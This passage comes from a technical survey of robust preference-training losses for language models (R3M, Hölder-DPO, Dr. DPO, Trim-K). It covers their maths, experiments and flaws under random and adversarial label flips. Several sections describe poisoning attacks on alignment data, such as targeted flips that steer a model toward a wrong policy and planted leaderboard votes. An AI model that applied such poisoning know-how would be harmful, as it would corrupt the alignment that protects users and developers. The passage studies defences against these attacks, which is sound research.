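R3M's wins under stochastic corruption are puzzling, because those labels contain no outliers. At τ = 1 the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and at τ = 2 or 3 they follow it with smaller rewards in the same order, so the ordinary loss is the right one for them. R3M may have done better because it limited overfitting or because its developers had more settings to choose from. They tried nine values of λ and, for both methods, picked the settings that gave the highest true return.

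The chosen values of λ don't follow the amount of corruption either. For both Ant and Hopper, the strictest cap, 0.1, worked best under the mildest myopic corruption, and caps of 0.5 or 0.6 worked best under heavier corruption. The cap more plausibly explains the result under irrational corruption, because it most reduces the pull of flipped labels on clear-cut pairs. Under all three kinds of corruption, the pairs with positive offsets did contain a much higher share of wrong labels than the rest.

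### Language models

For the language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF dialogues and on Reddit summaries, first without adding label errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training, and an answer counted as a win only if Claude preferred it in both orders of presentation. The table gives win rates (%) from the conference version of the paper, with intervals over three seeds.

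| Method | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.2 ± 3.9 | 60.0 ± 1.0 |
| IPO | 53.6 ± 2.0 | 51.9 ± 1.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 59.5 ± 0.5 |
| Data filtering | 53.3 ± 0.7 | 63.2 ± 0.7 |
| R3M with DPO | 63.5 ± 3.2 | 62.3 ± 0.2 |

Data filtering trims the pairs that the model fits poorly. It trains a DPO model, drops the pairs with low margins and trains again, which takes twice the compute. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries but much worse on dialogue, where it also did worse than plain DPO.

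On summaries, R3M's advantage over DPO is small but clear. On dialogue, the intervals overlap, and R3M's lead over SLiC-HF is less than a point. SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, which gives equal influence to every pair below a set margin and none to pairs above it. This also caps each pair's influence, so the similar results might mean that the exact form of the cap matters little. In the longer version of the paper, the dialogue scores were 59.9% for DPO, 61.9% for DPO with dropout (an ordinary way to limit overfitting), and 64.1% for R3M.

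The size of the gain on dialogue is hard to explain by outliers alone. The developers tried only values of λ between 0.75 and 0.85 on that task, so R3M could reduce a wrong label's influence on training by at most a quarter. Only 1.2% of pairs had a nonzero offset. If that share was typical of the whole run, R3M changed very few updates, and those only slightly.

On summaries, 10.8% of pairs had an offset. Bukharin and colleagues take these shares as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences, and Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that had offsets. But an offset only means that the model assigns the label a low probability, below 25% at λ = 0.75. If annotators prefer one response 90% of the time, one honest label in ten favors the other response, and an accurate model gives that label a probability of only 10%. The share of labels with offsets also depends on how large the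 model's margins have become, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate.

They then flipped 10% and 20% of the labels at random. R3M still scored higher than DPO at both rates on both tasks, with a larger gain on summaries. On dialogue, all the scores were within about 0.05 of each other on a 0-to-2 scale, so this test barely distinguishes the methods.

### Tests with known errors

In simulations, Tibshirani flipped labels in one of two classes and measured accuracy on clean test data. When no labels were flipped, logistic regression scored 96.6% with or without offsets. When 30% of that class was flipped, offsets raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%. In a harder version with 50 features, offsets raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 81.1%, while a model that estimates the flip rate of each class reached 87.1%.

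Offsets were more competitive when the errors were systematic. When Tibshirani flipped every negative example in a region far from the decision boundary, offsets gave 91.7%, the flip-rate model 91.2% and ordinary logistic regression 87.1%. Errors near the boundary are harder to correct because logistic regression already gives both labels a substantial probability there.

Searches turn up only one later head-to-head comparison, by Luo and colleagues. They simulated a linear reward and included a logistic fit with ℓ1-penalised offsets, which has the same structure as R3M. They tuned every method on clean validation data. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the relative error of the weights was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.39 with the offsets. But the offsets barely changed the angle between the fitted and true weights, which was 0.383 for DPO and 0.377 with the offsets. Nearly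 all the improvement was in the length of the weight vector, so the offsets did little to correct how responses were ranked.

The offsets did improve the direction when 5% or 10% of labels were wrong and all the errors were on clear-cut pairs, reducing the angle from 0.150 to 0.121. But because R3M treats all unlikely labels alike, it flagged 35% of the correct labels along with 99% of the flips, and only 19% of its flags were right. Trimmed logistic regression flagged 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the correct labels, and its angle was 0.095. Luo and colleagues didn't include R3M in their language-model experiments.

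She and Owen address the weakness of ℓ1 offsets with a penalty that stops growing. Once a larger offset adds no further penalty, a sufficiently implausible label no longer influences the fit. Luo and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in their method, which had the lowest angle in the clear-cut test, 0.092. With an ℓ1 penalty and a linear reward, the problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. A penalty that levels off makes the problem nonconvex and brings back the bad local minima of redescending losses.

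## A loss that ignores implausible labels: Hölder-DPO

Under R3M, a flipped label has a fixed influence on the reward model, however implausible the label is under that model. Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa and colleagues proposed, instead uses a redescending loss, so a label's influence falls to zero as the label becomes less plausible, as it does for distant matches under the Geman–McClure loss. The method also estimates what fraction of the labels is wrong and lists the suspect ones.

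### From a logarithm to a power

The model gives a recorded label with margin *m* the probability *p* = σ(*m*). DPO's loss is −log *p*, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the data and the model that is very sensitive to observations with a probability near zero under the model.

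Fujisawa and colleagues replace this divergence with one from a more robust family, the Hölder divergences. They choose the density power divergence, which uses powers of *p* where DPO uses its logarithm. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\ell(m)=-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}+\gamma\,p^{1+\gamma},$$

where γ is a positive number that the developer sets, 2 by default. This loss is 0 when *p* = 0 and −1 when *p* = 1, so even the worst-fitting label costs only 1 more than a perfectly fitted one.

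The slope of the loss with respect to *p* is $-\gamma(1+\gamma)p^{\gamma-1}(1-p)$, and the slope of *p* with respect to *m* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives the strength with which the label pulls its margin up:

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2 .$$

The factor (1 − *p*)² makes the pull small when the model already agrees with the label, as in DPO, and the factor $p^{\gamma}$ makes it small when the model strongly disagrees. At γ = 2 the pull is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which peaks at 0.375 when the margin is zero.

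### The pull of an implausible label under each loss

The table compares this pull with that of other losses, for labels that are mildly, strongly and extremely implausible under the model. For IPO, the penalty strength τ equals β, and the figures omit a constant factor. cDPO and rDPO assume that 20% of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Margin −1 | Margin −5 | Margin −20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
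| IPO (squared) | 3 | 11 | 41 | infinite |
| DPO (logistic) | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1 |
| cDPO | 0.531 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| rDPO | 1.064 | 1.327 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| R3M, λ = 0.2 (capped) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.867 | 0.270 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before normalising | 0.197 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.232 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |

At a margin of −5, a label pulls about 3,700 times harder under DPO than under Hölder-DPO.

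Fujisawa and colleagues prove results of this kind for a flipped pair's influence on the trained parameters. They let the model's reward for the response recorded as the loser grow without limit, and call a loss redescending if the pair's influence then goes to zero. In their analysis, the influence is unbounded under IPO. Under DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO it is bounded but doesn't go to zero, and under Hölder-DPO it goes to zero.

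Two of the printed formulas contain slips. The IPO formula applies a logistic function to the margin, which would make IPO's influence bounded, but the derivative in the appendix correctly omits that function. The cDPO formula subtracts the reversed-label term instead of adding it. Neither slip changes the conclusions about IPO or cDPO.

The theorem assumes a bounded gradient of the log-probabilities, which rules out extreme leverage points. Hölder-DPO doesn't need that assumption for a linear reward head. A pair with a feature difference of length *L* that contradicts the fitted weights has a margin proportional to −*L*. Its influence on the weights is *L* times a factor that shrinks exponentially in *L*, so it goes to zero as *L* grows. Under DPO or R3M, the influence keeps growing with *L*.

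However, influence is a derivative taken at a corrupted fraction of zero, so an influence of zero means only that the first few implausible flips do no harm. It doesn't give a breakdown point or cover a dataset with 25% wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues extend the argument to heavy corruption by adding an assumption about how unlikely flipped labels are under the correct model.

### Was it the first?

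Fujisawa and colleagues describe Hölder-DPO as the first preference loss with a provable redescending property. The most obvious challenger is ROPO, which is not among the five existing losses in their theorem. Liang and colleagues designed ROPO so that a pair's weight falls once the model contradicts the label strongly enough. But the weight stops falling at

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2},$$

where α sets how much the main component outweighs the small amount of DPO loss that ROPO adds. This floor is about 1/4 at their usual setting, α = 14, and it comes entirely from the DPO part. The main component, σ(−*m*), has a pull of *p*(1 − *p*), which does go to zero. ROPO's filtering step also gives the worst-fitting pairs a weight of exactly zero. ROPO's combined loss is therefore not redescending, although two of its ingredients are.

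Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), is a stronger challenger. It multiplies DPO's usual weight by $p^{1/\beta'}$ and divides by the average of $p^{1/\beta'}$ over the dataset, with β′ = 1 by default. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. As a label becomes implausible, its weight goes to zero, because the numerator goes to zero while the average stays well above zero as long as most pairs still fit.

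Fujisawa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their influence formula for Dr. DPO takes the average over the flipped pairs alone. The flipped pairs then have an average weight of 1 by construction, so their influence can't vanish. Elsewhere in the same proof, the gradient's denominator is the average over the whole dataset. Dr. DPO meets their definition of redescending if the influence formula uses that denominator.

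The two methods are closely related. In the influence theorem for Hölder-DPO, the weight is $p^{\gamma}(1-p)$, which is Dr. DPO's weight before normalising, with β′ = 1/γ. The training loss has an extra factor of 1 − *p* because Fujisawa and colleagues could not compute an integral in the density power divergence. They replaced it with an average over the training pairs, which adds a second term to each pair's gradient.

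Hölder-DPO is therefore not the first redescending preference loss, although Fujisawa and colleagues may well have been the first to analyse such losses in these terms. One of the losses they compare it with in their experiments, Dr. DPO, is also redescending.

### What the default setting does to random flips

At γ = 2, the pull 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² is the same for margins of 3 and −3. If the model has learned to prefer one response by 3, a flipped label on that pair pulls as hard as a correct one, whereas under DPO it would pull much harder. At γ = 2, the majority label among similar pairs therefore determines their margin.

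The losses for a label and its reverse also add up to a constant, −1, so random flips at any rate below one half leave the best fit unchanged, as with ROPO's main component. This holds even when the flipped labels look plausible, and it may explain much of Hölder-DPO's success in tests with random flips.

The price is that the strength of a preference disappears. Suppose many people label one pair, nothing else constrains its margin, and a share *q* prefers the first response. For γ below 2, the best margin is

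$$\frac{1}{2-\gamma}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary log-odds, as in DPO, and random flips shrink it by the same amount. (The loss is then the Brier score used in forecasting, (1 − *p*)², minus a constant.) As γ approaches 2, the margin goes to infinity for any *q* above one half, as it does under ROPO's main component.

The replaced integral causes this distortion. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence sums over both possible labels of each pair. If the second term of the loss did the same, the pull at γ = 2 would be 6*p*(1 − *p*)², which also goes to zero for implausible labels, but the best margin would match the observed share *q*. Such a loss would preserve the strength of preferences, although random flips would shrink its margins as they shrink DPO's. Fujisawa and colleagues list their coarse approximation of the divergence as a limitation.

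### Estimating the corrupted fraction

If flipped labels contribute almost nothing to the fit, the model is in effect fitted to the clean share of the data, 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by a scale factor ξ and solve for the value that fits best, which should be close to 1 − ε. With $p_i$ for the probability of label *i* and $\bar p$ for the average over all labels, the estimate is

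$$\hat\xi=\bar p\;\frac{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma}},\qquad \hat\varepsilon=1-\hat\xi .$$

The factor $\bar p$ corrects the ratio of sums, which is never below 1 because raising a probability to a higher power can't increase it. The corrected formula is exact when the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, because the ratio is then 1 and $\bar p$ is the clean share.

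The paper gives the final step as min{0, 1 − $\hat\xi$}. Since $\hat\xi$ never exceeds 1, this would always be zero, so the minimum must be a misprint for a maximum. The rest of the formula agrees with the derivation in the appendix.

The program sorts the pairs by $p_i$ and flags the lowest fraction $\hat\varepsilon$ as suspected mislabels. This uses only the model's probabilities, so it takes far less computation than methods that compute a gradient for every pair, and it requires no checked labels.

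But the formula measures how unequal the model's probabilities are, so the estimate is zero whenever they are all equal. An untrained model, with every margin at zero, therefore gives an estimate of 0%. A model that has correctly learned that a set of labels is purely random also gives 0%, although half of those labels may be flipped.

Honest disagreement among annotators has the opposite effect. Suppose annotators prefer one response in every pair with probability 0.9, nobody flips a label, and the model's probabilities match theirs exactly. At γ = 2, the formula gives an estimate of 8.8% wrong labels. If the probability is 0.75 instead, the estimate is 14.6%. If training pushes the margins towards infinity, as it tends to at γ = 2, the estimate approaches the share of labels that disagree with the model, whether or not anyone flipped them.

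### Experiments with known flips

The first test used film reviews from IMDb. Fujisawa and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of each review and had it write four continuations, which make six pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, with between 10% and 40% of the labels flipped at random.

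Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the flip rate rose. It kept improving during training, while the other methods stopped improving early. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate for rates up to 20% and then levelled off.

The next table shows the results for different values of γ when 40% of labels were flipped. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were flipped. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of all flipped pairs that the method flagged.

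| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 79% | 86% |

The default of γ = 2 flags few correct labels but misses nearly half of the flips. Deleting the flagged pairs would leave about 24% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with 10% at γ = 6. Precision falls at higher γ partly because the lists are longer, and each additional pair is less suspicious than the ones before it. A developer would need to know the true flip rate to choose the best γ from such a table, but the rewards are similar for values from 2 to 8, so the choice matters little for training itself.

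The losses at γ = 1 and γ = 2 are both redescending, but at γ = 2 flipped labels on confident pairs no longer outweigh correct ones. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 raised the reward by more than any later increase in γ, which suggests that the balance between correct and flipped labels matters at least as much as whether the pull eventually reaches zero.

The second test used Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF with 42,500 training pairs, in which curators replaced poor responses with ones written by GPT-4. Fujisawa and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 with up to 40% of labels flipped, then used a small judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, to compare the models' answers with the preferred responses in the test set. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to exceed 50%. It also estimated the flip rate and detected flipped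 pairs almost perfectly.

Flipped labels are unusually easy to detect in both datasets. In the IMDb test, the classifier's scores determined the clean labels and near-ties were left out, so no clean label favoured the worse response. In Golden HH, the better response usually came from GPT-4 and the worse one from an older model, so a model could probably identify most flips from GPT-4's style.

Luo and colleagues tried to detect random flips under harder conditions, using UltraFeedback pairs and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method found only 30–31% of the flips, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped. They didn't run Hölder-DPO on this task, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that near-perfect detection depends heavily on the data.

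Fujisawa and colleagues also trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. To save memory, they trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

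Hölder-DPO scores about 5 points higher than DPO, and Dr. DPO achieves roughly half that gain. The results have no error bars. They also don't include a test on unflipped labels, so they don't measure any drop in performance the loss may cause on clean data.

### The 25% estimate for HH-RLHF

Fujisawa and colleagues then trained Phi-2 on the HH-RLHF labels without adding flips. The method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, the highest figure among three datasets. This matches the earlier reports of inconsistent feedback, but the formula doesn't separate inconsistency from error. A confident model would produce the same 25% if annotators sincerely disagreed with the usual preference in a quarter of the pairs. The figure could also be too low, because on IMDb, with the same γ, the method estimated 24% when the true rate was 40%.

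Fujisawa and colleagues print two flagged pairs, both with replies to harmful requests. In one, a user asks how to take cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Neither response refuses. In the camera example, the recorded winner is vague, while the loser describes how to conceal a camera in a replica of a common object. They argue that the loser is more helpful, so the label is flipped. But an annotator who wanted the less harmful of two bad answers would choose the vague one. HH-RLHF contains judgments of harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the label could easily be correct.

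Removing the flagged pairs nevertheless improved the win rate of every method Fujisawa and colleagues tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. They explain that simpler methods work better once most of the noise is gone. The form of the loss supports this, since Hölder-DPO gives little weight to correct pairs that the model hasn't learned yet, while DPO gives them the most weight.

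On HH-RLHF, Hölder-DPO was more useful for filtering the data than for training the final model. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removing wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues don't report results for removing the same number of pairs at random, or for removing those with the lowest margins under plain DPO. Removing difficult or contradictory pairs could also raise a win rate that doesn't reward refusals.

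### When flipped labels look plausible

The estimate and the list of suspects both assume that the right model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero, or more precisely, that the average of $p^{\gamma}$ over flipped labels is negligible. For pairs with a true preference of 0.9, the average of $p^2$ is 0.09 for flipped labels and 0.73 for unflipped ones, so the assumption is roughly right. For pairs with a true preference of 0.6, the averages are 0.24 and 0.28, so flipped labels look almost the same as unflipped ones.

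No other loss can recover information that a single label doesn't contain. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true margin *d* is known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it is flipped is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}} .$$

That is 12% at a margin of 2 and 27% at a margin of 1. Close pairs need more labels, even with a better loss.

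### Dependence on the starting point

The loss flattens out for implausible labels, which makes it non-convex, so gradient descent may not reach the best fit. DPO-style training has a reasonable starting point because every margin is zero at first and every pair has the same weight. Early updates follow the majority of labels. Later, labels that contradict what the model has learned begin to lose influence, even where the model is wrong.

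Larger values of γ make this worse. Suppose 74% of the labels on a pair prefer the first response. At γ = 4, the expected loss has a peak at a margin of −0.52. Gradient descent increases the margin from any point above the peak, but below it the minority's labels outweigh the majority's and the margin falls without limit. Training starts at a margin of zero, which is above the peak. But pairs share the network's weights, so updates from other pairs can push this pair's margin below the peak before its own labels have had much effect.

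A possible remedy, drawn from graduated non-convexity, is to start with a small γ and raise it as the model improves. Fujisawa and colleagues kept γ fixed during training and left adaptive choices to future work. Luo and colleagues found that the precision of their flags rose from 17–42% to 24–50% in a second pass through the data. This supports waiting until the model is reasonably good before acting on its disagreements with the labels.

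### Surprising labels that are correct

A redescending loss treats a wrong label and a correct one the same way if they are equally implausible under the model. This is rarely a problem in registration, because a true match fits the right transformation to within a known error. But a correct preference label can be arbitrarily implausible under the model. It can contradict everything the model has learned from other pairs and still be the most useful label in the dataset.

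Suppose longer medical answers are usually better, but for a few drug combinations the right answer is a short warning. A model that has learned to prefer long answers might give the correct labels on those prompts a margin of −5. DPO would change the model strongly to correct the mistake, whereas Hölder-DPO would barely change it, and the filtering step would rank these pairs among the first to delete. The model would then score well on the filtered data while remaining wrong about the drug combinations.

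Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues study a related case, in which a language model produces its own training labels by majority vote. They prove that more votes reduce random variation but can't correct a systematically wrong majority, and that such a majority can look highly reliable. Hölder-DPO makes the problem worse, because labels that contradict a mistaken majority lose their influence on training.

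The same problem arises with minority opinions as with rare facts. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats the majority view in the data as the target and departures from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, but inappropriate and potentially harmful where people are forming opinions or deliberating. For those uses, they recommend methods that protect under-represented groups.

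A developer can reduce the risk by having people review the flagged labels before deleting any. At 93% precision, as on IMDb, reviewers would mostly confirm the flags. At 50% or less, as in Luo and colleagues' test, automatic deletion would discard at least one correct label for every flipped label it removed, including the correct labels the model had most to learn from.

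## Removing influential pairs when flips are chosen by an adversary

Hölder-DPO depends on flipped labels being implausible under the model. But an adversary can choose flips that are consistent with one another, so that once the model has learned from some of them, the others are no longer implausible.

Chosen flips also do more harm because their effects on the weights add up. Suppose 10,000 flipped labels each pull on the weights with strength 1. The total strength is 10,000 if they all pull in the same direction, but only about 100, the square root of 10,000, if their directions are unrelated, because most of the pulls then cancel. Random flips do have one systematic effect, shrinking the margins, but an adversary can choose the direction of the effect.

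Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that, in experiments with language models, corruption chosen by an adversary did more harm than random corruption of the same small share of the data. Leaderboards have a similar weakness. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings, and another in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

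Yang, Xu and Lai designed a defence for DPO that removes the pairs whose labels would do the most harm if flipped, rather than trying to find the pairs that were flipped.

### A flip's effect on the gradient

Their version of DPO is the logistic regression on fixed features described earlier. With weights θ and feature difference *v*, the margin is *z* = β(θ · *v* − *b*), where *b* is the pair's fixed offset, which comes from the reference policy. If the label is correct, the gradient of its loss is

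$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v .$$

Flipping the label reverses the signs of *v* and *z*. Because σ(*z*) + σ(−*z*) = 1, the gradient becomes βσ(*z*)*v*. The flip has therefore changed the gradient by

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v+\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v=\beta v .$$

The weights have dropped out of the result. For β = 1 and a margin of 3, the correct label pulls with strength 0.05 times the length of *v*, and the flipped label pulls the other way with strength 0.95. At a margin of −3 the two numbers swap places, and at any margin they add up to 1. (IPO has the same property, since its gradient is linear in the margin. A flip shifts it by 2*v*/τ.)

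The length of this shift, β‖*v*‖, is the pair's *impact*. Swapping winner and loser doesn't change the length of *v*, so a developer can calculate every pair's impact before training, even if some labels have already been flipped and the developer doesn't know the adversary's goal.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

To use *Trim-K*, the developer picks a *K* that should be at least the number of flipped labels, deletes the *K* pairs with the highest impact, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. The rule doesn't use the labels, so unlike trimming by fit, it doesn't single out dissenting ones.

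*Soft-Trim-K* keeps those pairs but reduces their weight. The pair with the *r*-th highest impact gets the weight

$$e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}\quad\text{for } r\le K,$$

and all other pairs keep a weight of 1. Here τ sets how gentle the rule is. In the main experiments *K* was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the pair with the highest impact had a weight of 0.09 and the 48,000th had a weight of almost exactly 1. Together the 48,000 pairs kept about 38% of their original weight.

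### The worst case with and without trimming

Yang, Xu and Lai compare the gradient of defended training on attacked data with the gradient of plain DPO on the full, clean dataset. The difference has two parts: the *trimming bias*, which is the change trimming would cause even if every label were correct, and the *surviving harm*, which comes from flipped pairs that remain after trimming.

Let *N* be the number of pairs, *S* the total impact of the *K* deleted pairs, and δ the highest impact among the pairs that remain. At most *K* flips can survive, each with an impact of at most δ, and the average now runs over *N* − *K* pairs. The bound for Trim-K is

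$$\underbrace{\frac{S+K\delta}{N}}_{\text{trimming bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving harm}} .$$

Plain DPO has no defence, so it has no trimming bias. The worst case is that the adversary flips the *K* pairs with the highest impact and their effects are all in the same direction, which gives a bound of *S*/*N*. The table gives both bounds when every pair has an impact of 1 and the adversary flips 30% of the labels.

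| | Plain DPO | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming bias | 0 | 0.60 |
| Surviving harm | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Total | 0.30 | 1.03 |

Removing influential pairs can't help when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. The removed pairs were no more dangerous than the others, and removing them leaves fewer correct labels to outweigh the same number of flips.

Unequal impacts reduce the surviving harm, but they never bring the total below plain DPO's bound, because the total includes *S*/*N*. The theorem therefore can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang, Xu and Lai write that it doesn't rank the methods. The total is high because the bound on trimming bias assumes that the deleted pairs all pulled at full strength in one direction. Correct labels rarely do that, so the real bias may be much smaller.

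If the trimming bias were zero, Trim-K would have the better worst case whenever δ, the highest remaining impact, was less than (1 − *K*/*N*) times the average impact of the deleted pairs. With 30% flips, that threshold is 70% of the average. Trimming can therefore help only if the feature differences are unequal enough. In the main dataset they are quite unequal, since 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs have an impact of exactly zero. The embedding model reads only 256 tokens, so in many of these pairs the prompt probably left no room for the responses.

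A second theorem limits how far the attack can move the weights. A constant error in the gradient could push them a little further at every step, without end. Curvature in the loss opposes this, because the restoring pull grows with the distance from the minimum. If the gradient error is at most Δ and the curvature is at least μ, the attacked weights stay within

$$\frac{\Delta}{\mu}$$

of the clean ones, however long training lasts. The divergence between the two policies is then at most half the square of that distance. The theorem assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region around the reference policy, since the logistic loss flattens out far away and μ would fall to zero.

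The guarantee is very weak for the main experiment. The curvature μ is at most a quarter of the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction. The feature differences have squared lengths of at most 4, spread over 384 dimensions, so μ is at most 0.0026. Clean training moved the weights by about 20, so any gradient error above roughly 0.05 gives a bound larger than that distance.

Yang, Xu and Lai also tried adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference weights. This *regularisation* raises the curvature from μ to μ + λ, but it also keeps the model from fully reaching the clean solution.

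They describe their work as the first to design DPO methods that are robust to such adversaries, but there were earlier guarantees. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) reduced DPO with corrupted labels to logistic regression under linear assumptions. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) proved bounds that allow adversarial corruption. The newer work adds the trimming rule and its analysis.

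### Flipping 48,000 of 160,000 labels

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and compared three ways of flipping 30% of the labels. The first was random. In the *highest-impact attack*, the adversary flipped the 48,000 pairs with the highest impact. In the *targeted attack*, the adversary chose flips to steer training towards a particular wrong policy. Yang, Xu and Lai call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

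They measured how far each trained policy diverged from the one that plain DPO learned on clean data, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each. A divergence of 0 means the two policies are identical. Divergence doesn't measure response quality, and 98 of the 100 candidates came from a general pool, so most of them probably had little to do with the prompt.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-impact attack | Targeted attack |
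|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
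| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

In the clean column, the trimming methods used *K* = 0 and rDPO assumed no flips, so the zeros there are automatic.

Trim-K achieved its best result when the adversary flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. Trimming removed every flip, and divergence fell from 0.155 to 0.018. Deleting the same pairs from clean data also gives 0.018, so the remaining divergence is entirely trimming bias. This bias is small, considering that Trim-K discarded 30% of the data.

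Under the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It deleted only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs (42%), along with 27,768 correctly labelled pairs that had high impact. Trimming lowered the share of flipped pairs from 30% to 25%, but it apparently removed too much of the correct signal.

Regularisation was much more useful here. It reduced DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it a further 9.3%, to 0.118. Regularisation alone accounts for about 93% of the total improvement. But it also makes DPO diverge by 0.069 on clean labels, where plain DPO doesn't diverge at all.

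The researchers tested whether the choice of pairs matters by deleting the same number at random from those with nonzero impact, keeping the regularisation. Under the targeted attack, choosing pairs by impact was better by 0.009 and came out ahead in all ten trials. With random flips or clean labels, random deletion was slightly better. Random deletion also beat regularised DPO by about 0.003 under the targeted attack. It left the zero-impact pairs as a larger share of the data, which makes the penalty stronger relative to the remaining preferences. A stronger penalty without any trimming might therefore have achieved part of the gain.

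The distance between the trained weights and the clean solution suggests that the regularised methods mainly limit how much the model learns. After the targeted attack, this distance was 30.7 under DPO and 21.2 under regularised Trim-K. It was about 20 before training, so by this measure regularised Trim-K brought the model no closer to the clean solution. Trim-K did better against the highest-impact attack, with a final distance of 8.25.

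Similar caution applies to the results for WDPO and KLDPO. Both methods are meant to handle differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who will use the model. WDPO had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, but its results hardly varied between attacked and clean data. In this linear setting it works largely by penalising distance from the reference weights, and a model that training had not moved from its starting point would also score the same with or without an attack.

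### Why methods for random noise failed

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. Repeating the calculation above for its loss gives a shift of

$$\frac{\beta v}{1-2\hat\eta}$$

per flip, where $\hat\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. At 30% this is 2.5 times the shift under DPO. The larger pull on correct labels makes up for it when flips are random, but chosen flips gain the same factor of 2.5 in a direction that the correction doesn't anticipate.

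Dr. DPO failed for a different reason. Its loss gives little weight to labels that contradict the model. If the model has begun to fit a group of flips that agree with each other, the correct labels that oppose them now contradict the model and lose influence. Hölder-DPO wasn't in the comparison, but it could fail in the same way.

### Small attacks and a wrong guess at K

Yang, Xu and Lai repeated the targeted attack at several sizes on three datasets, using 6,000 training pairs from each. The next table gives the divergence when the policies choose only between the two responses in each held-out pair, so its numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

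| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO, regularised | Trim-K | Trim-K, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
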